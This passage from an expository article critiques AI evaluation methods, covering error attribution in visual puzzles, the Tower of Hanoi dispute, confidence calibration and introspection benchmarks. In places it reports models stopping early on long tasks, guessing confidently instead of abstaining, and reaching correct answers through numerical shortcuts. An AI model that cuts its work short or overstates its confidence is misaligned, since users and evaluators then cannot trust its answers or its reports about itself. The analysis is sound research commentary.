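Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to find out why they failed. They divided each solution into four steps: seeing the examples, working out the rule, seeing the test picture and applying the rule. If a model failed at several steps, they counted only the earliest failure. The table groups the two perception steps into one category and the two reasoning steps into another.

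| Puzzles and setup | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, pictures only | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| ACRE, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| ACRE, with LLaVA's descriptions | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| ACRE, with GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 | 41 |

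The researchers conclude that about 80% of failures came from perception. With pictures only, the table gives 103 out of 120, or 86%.

Counting only the earliest error exaggerates the importance of whatever comes first. Suppose a model misperceives 60% of puzzles and, independently, would reason wrongly on 60% of them. It fails 84% of the time. Counting only the earliest error would attribute 60 of every 84 failures, or 71%, to perception, even though the model is equally bad at both. Counting only the latest error would attribute the same 71% to reasoning.

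Something like this seems to have happened with Mini-ARC. When descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. The descriptions probably let GPT-4o get far enough in more of the puzzles for its reasoning to matter, rather than making its reasoning worse.

Leaving out the puzzles with a perception error gives a fairer measure of reasoning. GPT-4o failed 5 of the remaining 11 Mini-ARC puzzles with pictures only and 13 of the remaining 26 with descriptions, about half in both cases. Perfect perception might therefore raise its Mini-ARC score to around 50%, a large improvement but still far from solving the benchmark. The evidence that perception is the main obstacle is much stronger on ACRE, where LLaVA failed only 9 of 50 puzzles with GPT-4o's descriptions.

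GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models, so the balance between perception errors and reasoning errors may well be different for current ones.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Making a puzzle easier to perceive can also make a model look better at reasoning than it is. Beger and colleagues studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles about concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They gave each puzzle to three models as pictures or as text, with each colour written in the text as a number from 0 to 9. The models had to state the rule as well as produce the final grid.

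The researchers then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, worked on the examples for some unintended reason or was simply wrong. These are the results when the models could also run Python code:

| Model | Correct grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, pictures | Intended rules, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
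| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With text, the scores overstated how often the models had understood the concept. One puzzle showed a row of colours, and the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer. Converting the pictures to text made the grid easier to read, but it also gave the colours a numerical order that the models could use as a shortcut.

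When the models were given pictures, their scores understated their understanding. Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the correct grid, so many of its failures must have occurred after it had found the rule. For example, the models often misjudged the size of the grid, which alone makes an answer wrong.

People scored 73% on the same puzzles, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 27% for o3. The true gap could be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the total for people would be 26%. People also saw only pictures, so they couldn't use the numerical shortcut.

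### Adding knowledge to the prompt

Knowledge is easier to supply than perception, because an evaluator can write it in the prompt. In *FinEval-KR*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 finance problems that each require one formula. They first gave models the problem alone, then added the relevant variables and their values, and finally added the formula. To keep the prompts comparable, they added irrelevant information to the versions with less help.

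| Model | Problem alone | With variables | With variables and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for solving these problems. The formula is knowledge, but picking out the relevant numbers is closer to reading comprehension. The variables may also hint at the formula. For example, one problem asks for the annual growth rate of a fund that rose from 50,000 to 67,000 yuan, and a model that receives an "initial value", a "final value" and a "number of years" has a strong clue about how to combine them. No version of the test gives the model only the formula, so the study can't show how much the formula would have helped without the variables.

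The same problem shows how help can resolve an ambiguity in the answer key. The investor bought the fund at the beginning of 2022, and the final value is from 7 April 2025, nearly 3.3 years later. That gives a growth rate of about 9.4%. The answer key uses exactly three years, which gives 10.24%. A careful model could get the problem wrong, then get it right after the prompt tells it that the number of years is 3, for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of finance.

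Dou and colleagues automated the diagnosis for their main benchmark of 9,782 questions. When a model answers incorrectly, another language model finds the first wrong step and lists the knowledge that step required. The original model then tries again with that knowledge in its prompt. The researchers attribute the original failure to missing knowledge if the model now succeeds or makes its first error later, and to reasoning if it fails at the same step again.

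This rule has the same bias as counting the earliest error. A model that lacks both the knowledge and the reasoning skill will often get one step further on its second attempt, and under the rule this counts as a lack of knowledge alone. Some models will also succeed on the second attempt by chance, because the researchers let their answers vary randomly between attempts. A second attempt without the extra knowledge would show how often this happens.

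The hints are also specific. In one example, a model used an annual interest rate to calculate monthly payments, and the hint was that the calculation requires the monthly rate. The model may have known this and overlooked it. If so, and the hint prompts it to correct the mistake, the rule wrongly classifies an oversight as ignorance. Finance experts agreed with 93% of the automated diagnoses, which suggests that the judging model follows the rule well but doesn't remove these problems.

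Dou and colleagues also report that reasoning matters more than knowledge for the best models. They base this partly on a strong correlation between their reasoning score and accuracy. The reasoning score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Accuracy is also calculated from the number of correct answers, so the two would tend to rise together anyway.

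### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, a disagreement about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, showed how much can depend on the form of an answer. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and fifteen need 32,767.

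In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move for the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, starting at seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers suggested that current methods might be reaching fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

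In another test, the prompt included the solution algorithm, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that the main obstacle was carrying out a method rather than finding one. The models may already have known the algorithm, since the puzzle is famous, but the same thing happened with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a quick reply, raised two main objections. The first was that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, but models were still scored as failing them. The second was that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. The revised version acknowledges that the models failed well before this limit and proposes that they chose to stop early. One model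 had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen, who had Claude Opus write most of the comment, later said it wasn't meant as a serious rebuttal. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he called it a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen says he intended it as "obvious satire". Its argument about River Crossing was still right, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the impossible cases.

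The objection about length is weaker. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models usually made their first wrong move early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. A model can't have run out of space by then. The prospect of a long answer might have led it to work less carefully, but that different explanation would need its own evidence.

A small, constant error rate could also produce a sudden collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk ones, without becoming worse at choosing a move. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely next token, and it still failed at eight disks. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but the most likely move can still be wrong one time in a hundred.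 However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

### Asking for a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but gives no exact figure, and acknowledges that there were too few trials for a strong statistical conclusion. The result is still easy to believe. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly argued that a model that can't list over 32,000 moves can instantly write a script that lists them.

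Asking for a program shortens the answer, but it also removes other demands. The model no longer has to keep track of where the disks are or make thousands of moves without a mistake. The same short program works for any number of disks, so the model doesn't have to plan for 15 in particular, and the size of the puzzle, which Shojaee and colleagues varied to make it harder, hardly matters. The model may also simply have memorized the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise.

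Two later studies shortened the answers while still requiring the moves. The table compares what the four versions of the task require.

| Demand | Full list | Program | Batches of moves | One move at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a very long answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep track of the disks | Yes | No | Within a batch | No |
| Choose every move | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continue from a position partway through | No | No | Yes | Yes |
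| Write working code | No | Yes | No | No |

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often moving them back and forth without breaking a rule.

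The same researchers retested River Crossing using only cases with solutions. With 100 pairs of people and a boat that holds four, the puzzle takes up to 200 moves, and Gemini solved it reliably. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. A long list of moves therefore doesn't by itself make a model fail, at least when the moves follow a simple pattern.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) went further by having software keep track of the disks and block illegal moves. The model made one move, saw the new position and chose again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on smaller puzzles this way than when they wrote out the whole solution, and they often got stuck in loops.

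These retests are good evidence that answer length was not the only problem. But they also added a demand, because the model had to work out the next move from a position in the middle of the solution. That can be harder than continuing a sequence it has already begun, especially if it remembers the sequence from training. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and the models they connected to the software lacked extended reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about the reasoning models in the original dispute.

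Some of the disagreement was about what the puzzle should measure. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether models can carry out many logical steps on their own, so letting them write a program instead would defeat the purpose. Chan asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools it normally has. Writing out every move is an auxiliary demand if the target is solving the problem, but it is the thing to measure if the target is careful execution.

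## Separating what a model knows from whether it knows that it knows

Some items ask a model to answer a question and also to judge its own answer, for example by stating its confidence, predicting whether it will succeed, or declining to answer if it is unsure. These items test both first-order performance, which is how often the model's answers are right, and second-order performance, which is how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026) points out in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* that a model with fewer right answers can be more useful if it flags its errors accurately.

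Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and predict whether each answer is right. The evaluator gives one mark for every correct prediction.

| Model | Right answers | Predicts success when right | Predicts success when wrong | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| B | 90 | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| C | 50 | 90% | 10% | 90 |

Model A always predicts failure and model B always predicts success, so neither model's predictions distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Model C's predictions do, but all three models get 90 marks.

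Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, describes a scoring rule of this kind for one of five short tests of confidence. A model earns a mark by saying "I know" on a question it gets right or "I don't know" on one it gets wrong. Under that rule, a model that got everything wrong and always said "I don't know" would earn full marks. (A worked example in the same paper describes a different rule, under which the model's judgement has to match an answer key.)

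### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the tendency to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUC, using the model's stated confidence as the predicted probability.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model that states 10% confidence in every answer and gets 10% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing. A model that states 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one has a perfect AUC of 1, but it is badly calibrated if it is often wrong.

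The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Oliveira credits Murphy (1973) with splitting it into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

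Here $n_k$ is the number of answers given with confidence $p_k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the share of those that were right, and $\bar{y}$ is the share of all $N$ answers that were right. The terms measure miscalibration, discrimination and the unpredictability of the results.

If model A always states 10%, its score is 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. If model C states 90% when it predicts success and 10% when it predicts failure, its score is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25, which is also 0.09. Model C discriminates well, but its results are harder to predict because it is right half the time. An evaluator therefore needs to report the parts of the Brier score as well as the total.

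Oliveira found a clear case of poor discrimination in Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. On twelve factual questions, it stated 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once, but got only eight right. A system that sent answers below 80% confidence to a human for checking would have missed every error. The grading also marked a correct answer about the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics wrong because the model had included a winner's middle initial.

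On another 24 questions, the same model's confidence did track its accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.80). It scored 88 out of 100 on this test and 41 on the twelve factual questions, but the two scores come from different formulas. The 88 is a rescaled correlation, on which a model whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy would get 50. The 41 is based on the Brier score, with deductions for stating nearly the same confidence every time, and Oliveira chose the thresholds for those deductions after seeing the data. The individual answers are therefore better evidence than the 47-point gap that Oliveira emphasises.

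### Allowing for the difficulty of the task

Discrimination usually improves when the task gets easier, which makes it hard to compare models that perform differently on the task itself. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people detect faint signals in noise, explains why.

Suppose a model judges whether statements are true or false. The theory assumes that each statement produces some internal evidence, a number that tends to be higher for true statements but varies randomly. The model answers "true" if the number is above a threshold. The distance between the averages for true and false statements, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

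$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of true statements the model calls true, $F$ is the share of false statements it calls true, and $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If a model calls 84% of true statements true and 16% of false statements true, its d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

The model can base its confidence on the same evidence. Its confidence should be high when the number is far from the threshold and low when it is close. An ideal model with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time, and its confidence has an AUC of 0.80. With a d′ of 1, it is right 69% of the time and the AUC is 0.66. Both models use all their evidence, so the difference in AUC comes entirely from first-order performance.

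Cacioli credits Maniscalco and Lau (2012) with meta-d′, a measure designed to remove this effect. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal model would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 2, but its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones only as well as an ideal model's would at a d′ of 1, its meta-d′ is 1.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives 0.5, so the model's confidence reflects only half of the sensitivity shown by its answers. A ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gets more evidence after answering, for example by checking its work.

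The ratio removes the effect of task performance only if the theory's assumptions hold:

- The task has two possible answers. Open questions such as "Who discovered iodine?" don't fit the basic version.
- The evidence has a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of statement.
- The confidence comes from the same evidence as the answer, using thresholds that stay fixed during the test.
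- The questions are about equally difficult.

Benchmarks often violate the last assumption. Suppose half the statements are about famous people and half are about obscure ones. A model judges 95% of the famous half and 55% of the obscure half correctly, and it marks all its answers "sure" in the famous half and "unsure" in the obscure half. Within each half, its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. But over the whole test its ratio would be about 1.8, apparently better than ideal.

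The ratio is also unreliable when d′ is close to zero or when the model makes very few errors. Results also depend on how the evaluator asks for confidence. Cacioli cites a study by Dai (2026) in which models' measured sensitivity differed substantially between a 0–20 scale and a 0–100 scale, because models tend to choose round numbers.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery avoids numerical confidence by asking for decisions. It has 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social understanding, and Cacioli gave it to 20 models. In five of the areas, the model chose an answer, then said whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

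$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

Always withdrawing and never withdrawing both give a delta of zero, so this measure avoids the flaw that gave model A 90 marks.

Cacioli sorted the models into three profiles. Five showed blanket confidence, keeping at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. Eight were selective, with an average delta of at least 15 percentage points. Only DeepSeek R1 showed blanket withdrawal, withdrawing 91–99% of its answers even though it got every question right in four of the areas. An evaluator who counted only the answers it kept would conclude that it knew almost nothing.

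The profiles depend heavily on where Cacioli set the thresholds, since moving them by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. Blanket confidence is also ambiguous. Cacioli considers it consistent with a model that detects its errors without acting on them, but it is equally consistent with a model that doesn't detect them.

Some of the most striking deltas rest on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93.0 points on tasks about executive function, such as switching between rules. It answered 97.7% of the 88 items correctly, so it made only two errors. The delta is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones. Without this area, Sonnet's average delta would fall from 39.4, the highest of any model, to 26.0. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors in this area, so its delta there is undefined.

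The paper also reports that the rankings by accuracy and by delta are "largely inverted". For example, GLM-5 was the most accurate model but came ninth by delta, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was thirteenth in accuracy and second by delta. But the published ranks of 12 models show that the rank correlation across all 19 that Cacioli ranked is between −0.27 and 0.04, whatever the order of the other seven. The two rankings are therefore close to unrelated. This still supports measuring the two capacities separately, but it doesn't suggest that accurate models are worse at recognising their errors.

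In the sixth area, models decided before answering whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct direct answer earned one mark, a correct answer with a hint earned half a mark, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it can recognise its errors afterwards but doesn't adjust its approach beforehand. But under this scoring, a hint is worth asking for only when the model's chance of being right without it is below 50%. Sonnet was right about nine times in ten, so it had little reason to ask.

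### Guessing rates on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), presents it as a measure of both whether models recall facts accurately and whether they abstain when they don't know enough. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

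The firm reports accuracy and what it calls the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give a correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

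The table compares the three models from October. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Opus was right about 65% of the time.

| Model | Right | Questions not answered correctly | Guessing rate on those | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 1,260 | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 1,050 | 50% | 17% | 48 |
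| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 1,560 | 4% | 2% | 46 |

Opus and Argon have almost the same net score for different reasons. Opus gives more right answers than Argon but often guesses, which Argon almost never does.

Each model's guessing rate is based only on the questions it can't answer, and these differ between models. Suppose two models both guess on 60% of the law questions they can't answer and 10% of the medical ones. If one can't answer 300 law questions and 100 medical ones, its overall rate is 47.5%. If the other can't answer 100 law questions and 300 medical ones, its overall rate is 22.5%, even though both guess at the same rate on each topic. A gap as large as the one between 4% and 59% probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, but a gap of a few points might not.

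An evaluator could instead divide the number of wrong answers by all 3,000 questions. All models would then have the same denominator, but a model could improve its result just by knowing more. Comparing two models only on the questions that both fail would also give them the same denominator, without rewarding either model for knowing more.

A low guessing rate also doesn't show that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. The rate doesn't penalize a model for withholding right answers it could have given, so a model that never answered would have a perfect rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the guessing rate separately in its overall index of model intelligence, with weights of 10% and 5%, and a model that never answered would get the full 5%.

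Caution affects accuracy too. Carbon was right on 10% more of the questions than Argon and wrong on about 2.5% more. Carbon may know more facts, or it may know the same facts and be more willing to answer. To find out, an evaluator would have to make Argon answer every question.

Differences between models suggest that how often a model guesses is at least partly separate from how much it knows. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

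Two older OpenAI models show the same separation on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer of the two, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

These figures are also some evidence of second-order ability. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If it knew about as much as o4-mini and abstained at random, it would have been right on only about 12% of all the questions. It must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, unless it knew much more than o4-mini.

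### Does a model's own activity predict its errors best?

A model can have good second-order performance without any special knowledge of itself, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity holds information about the correctness of its own answers that another model's activity lacks. Such information would count as privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer could not infer from the same text.

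The researchers used three open-weight models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). They recorded each model's internal activity when it reached the end of a question, before it answered. They then trained simple classifiers to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. For Llama, for example, one classifier used Llama's own activity, while others used the activity of Qwen or Gemma reading the same question.

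On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity predicted whether it would answer correctly little or no better than the other model's activity did. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a classifier that detected from Gemma's activity that Gemma would succeed would usually be right about Llama too.

To remove that help, the researchers compared the classifiers on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now predicted its success about 5% better, for all three models on all three question sets. On mathematical questions, it still gave no advantage.

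The difference makes sense because whether a model can recall a fact depends on its particular training, while much of what makes a mathematics problem hard is visible in the problem itself. The factual advantage also grew in the models' later layers, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts.

The 5% probably overstates the advantage. The researchers trained the classifiers on all the questions, where Gemma's success was a good sign that Llama would succeed too. On the questions in the comparison, Llama always failed when Gemma succeeded. A classifier that had learned to rely on Gemma's success would therefore tend to be wrong on those questions. But a classifier can make this error only if Gemma's activity contains information about Gemma's own success, so the error doesn't explain away the result.

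The mathematical result also covers only what a model's activity reveals before it starts working. Success on a long problem depends partly on whether the model makes a mistake while solving it, and no information about that mistake exists when the model has only read the question. The model might still recognise the mistake afterwards.

As with Huang and colleagues' classifiers for planning puzzles, the model may not use the information a classifier finds, let alone be able to describe its internal states or predict its own wording. If Llama's activity indicates that it doesn't know a fact but it answers with 100% confidence, its second-order performance is still poor.

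## Separating self-knowledge from general knowledge and inference

Self-modelling items ask a model for a fact about itself, a prediction of its behaviour or a report of an internal state. A model can answer each kind correctly from general knowledge or inference, without using any information that only it has.

| What the item asks for | Example | How a model could succeed in an ordinary way |
|---|---|---|
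| A fact about itself | In what year does your training data end? | It memorised the year in training, or copies it from the prompt |
| A prediction of its behaviour | Would you change a correct answer if the user objected? | It knows how language models usually behave |
| A report of an internal state | Is your sampling temperature high or low? | It infers the setting from text it has just written |

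(Sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.)

None of these requires privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) compares such access to the way people know they are hungry. They know it without watching themselves, while everyone else must infer it from their expression or what they say.

Whether a model's true statement about itself reflects privileged access depends on where the statement came from. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that correctly says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from the same data. Without such feedback, the statement might reflect privileged access. They consider "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" unlikely to qualify, because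 the training data or the prompt probably contains it. A model's training cutoff probably appears there too, so the iodine question tests whether a model knows a fact about itself but not whether it has privileged access.

### The same question is a different item for each model

IRT assumes that every test-taker faces the same item, with the same difficulty. The iodine question doesn't meet this assumption because the right answer is 214 for a model with a 2025 cutoff and 212 for one with a 2023 cutoff.

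A grader who knows each model's cutoff can score their different answers, but the question is still harder for a model whose developer never supplied the date. Under item response theory, that model's failures would count as a lack of ability. Checking for differential item functioning wouldn't solve this, because it requires many test-takers in each group, and each model may be a group of its own.

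The problem is worse for predictions of behaviour, because the model's own behaviour determines the right answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answer. A model that always says no would score 95% if edits change its answer 5% of the time, but only 50% if they change it half the time.

Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only how often the model's answers change. On this measure, some small and mid-sized models scored higher than several stronger ones. The models still aren't fully comparable, because the first model in the example can gain at most 5 points over its dummy predictor, while the second can gain 50. If stronger models change their answers less often, their possible gain is smaller.

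Some of the failures are clear without any adjustment. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school math problem whose answer was 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

### The Self-Execution Benchmark

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models three tests of self-prediction:

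- A model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it judged which of several candidate words had been on its list.
- It predicted whether it would answer or refuse each of about 1,000 requests.
- It ranked groups of four exam questions by how hard they would be for it. The true ranking depended first on whether it answered correctly, then on how many tokens it used.

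Guessing would score 50% on every test. The best score on the word test was 63%, from o4-mini. On the ranking test, larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%. From these scores, the researchers conclude that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour.

However, 50% is the wrong baseline for the word test. Most of the candidate words were not on the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%, and perhaps above 63%. The models instead tended to answer "yes" too often.

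The refusal test also makes several demands besides self-prediction. The model judged whether its own response had answered the request, and the researchers counted answers in the wrong format as errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, far below chance, and the score alone doesn't show which of these demands caused the low result.

High scores would also be ambiguous, because a model could rank exam questions fairly well just by knowing that some topics are hard for most models. Ezra and colleagues suggest that the benchmark measures something other benchmarks don't, because its scores correlated at only 0.59 with general ability. But with 15 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong.

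A simpler exercise gives more direct evidence of poor self-knowledge. The researchers asked each model to write a question it would probably get wrong. One small Llama model chose "What is the capital of France?" and then answered it correctly. Nearly all the other models also wrote factual questions they could answer.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model does?

The cross-model control compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of the same behaviour. If general knowledge of language models were enough, the other model should do equally well.

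Binder and colleagues introduced a demanding version in 2024. They trained a model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first model, and tested both on new kinds of prompts. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Predictions by Llama 3.1 70B | Predictions by GPT-4o |
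|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model predicted it, by an average of about 15 percentage points. Testing both directions matters because, if only Llama had predicted itself better, its behaviour might have been easy for Llama to learn for some other reason, or GPT-4o might have been a poor predictor in general. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

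The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Memorised facts about its old behaviour can't easily explain why its predictions matched the new behaviour more often.

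Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded by self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its response might internally compute the response, then pick out that character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of a story's protagonist, since a model can't compute a whole story before producing its first word.

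The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5%.

### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have such an advantage without special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. The table gives the range of scores for ten models.

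| Task | Scores |
|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of its own response | 38–60% |
| Predict how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after written reasoning | 54–70% |
| Identify which of several similar prompts produced its response | 36–61% |
| Guess a secret word from clues it wrote earlier | 91–99% |

Averaged over the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

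The advantage may not extend to all four tasks. The results include a row labelled "Self Introspection", which seems to be the average for models predicting themselves. If so, these models scored about 2 points above the ten-model average on upcoming words and 6 above on dilemmas, but 4 below on identifying prompts and 1 below on clues.

In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would decide after reasoning were closer to its actual decisions than its immediate answers were. But being asked to predict the result of careful reasoning may simply make a model answer more carefully. The researchers' analysis of a Qwen model fits this explanation. They found that the self-prediction prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. Asking a model to predict another model's reasoned decision would help show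 whether the benefit is specific to predicting itself.

### What the control misses when models are similar

The size of a self-advantage depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose a model predicts its own answers by simulating itself, and is right 90% of the time. A second model does the same, but gives the result as its prediction of the first model. If the two models give the same answer to 95% of prompts, the second will be right about the first roughly 0.90 × 0.95 = 86% of the time. If they agree on only 40% of prompts, it will be right about 36% of the time. (This ignores lucky errors and assumes that agreement and successful simulation are independent.)

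The first model has the same access to itself in both cases, but its advantage is 4 points in one and 54 in the other. A large advantage may therefore mainly reflect differences between the models, and both models may have real access to themselves even when the advantage is small.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to control for similarity between models. Like Hu and Frank, they tested a model's knowledge of grammar both by asking it and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to sentences. If the model has privileged access, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

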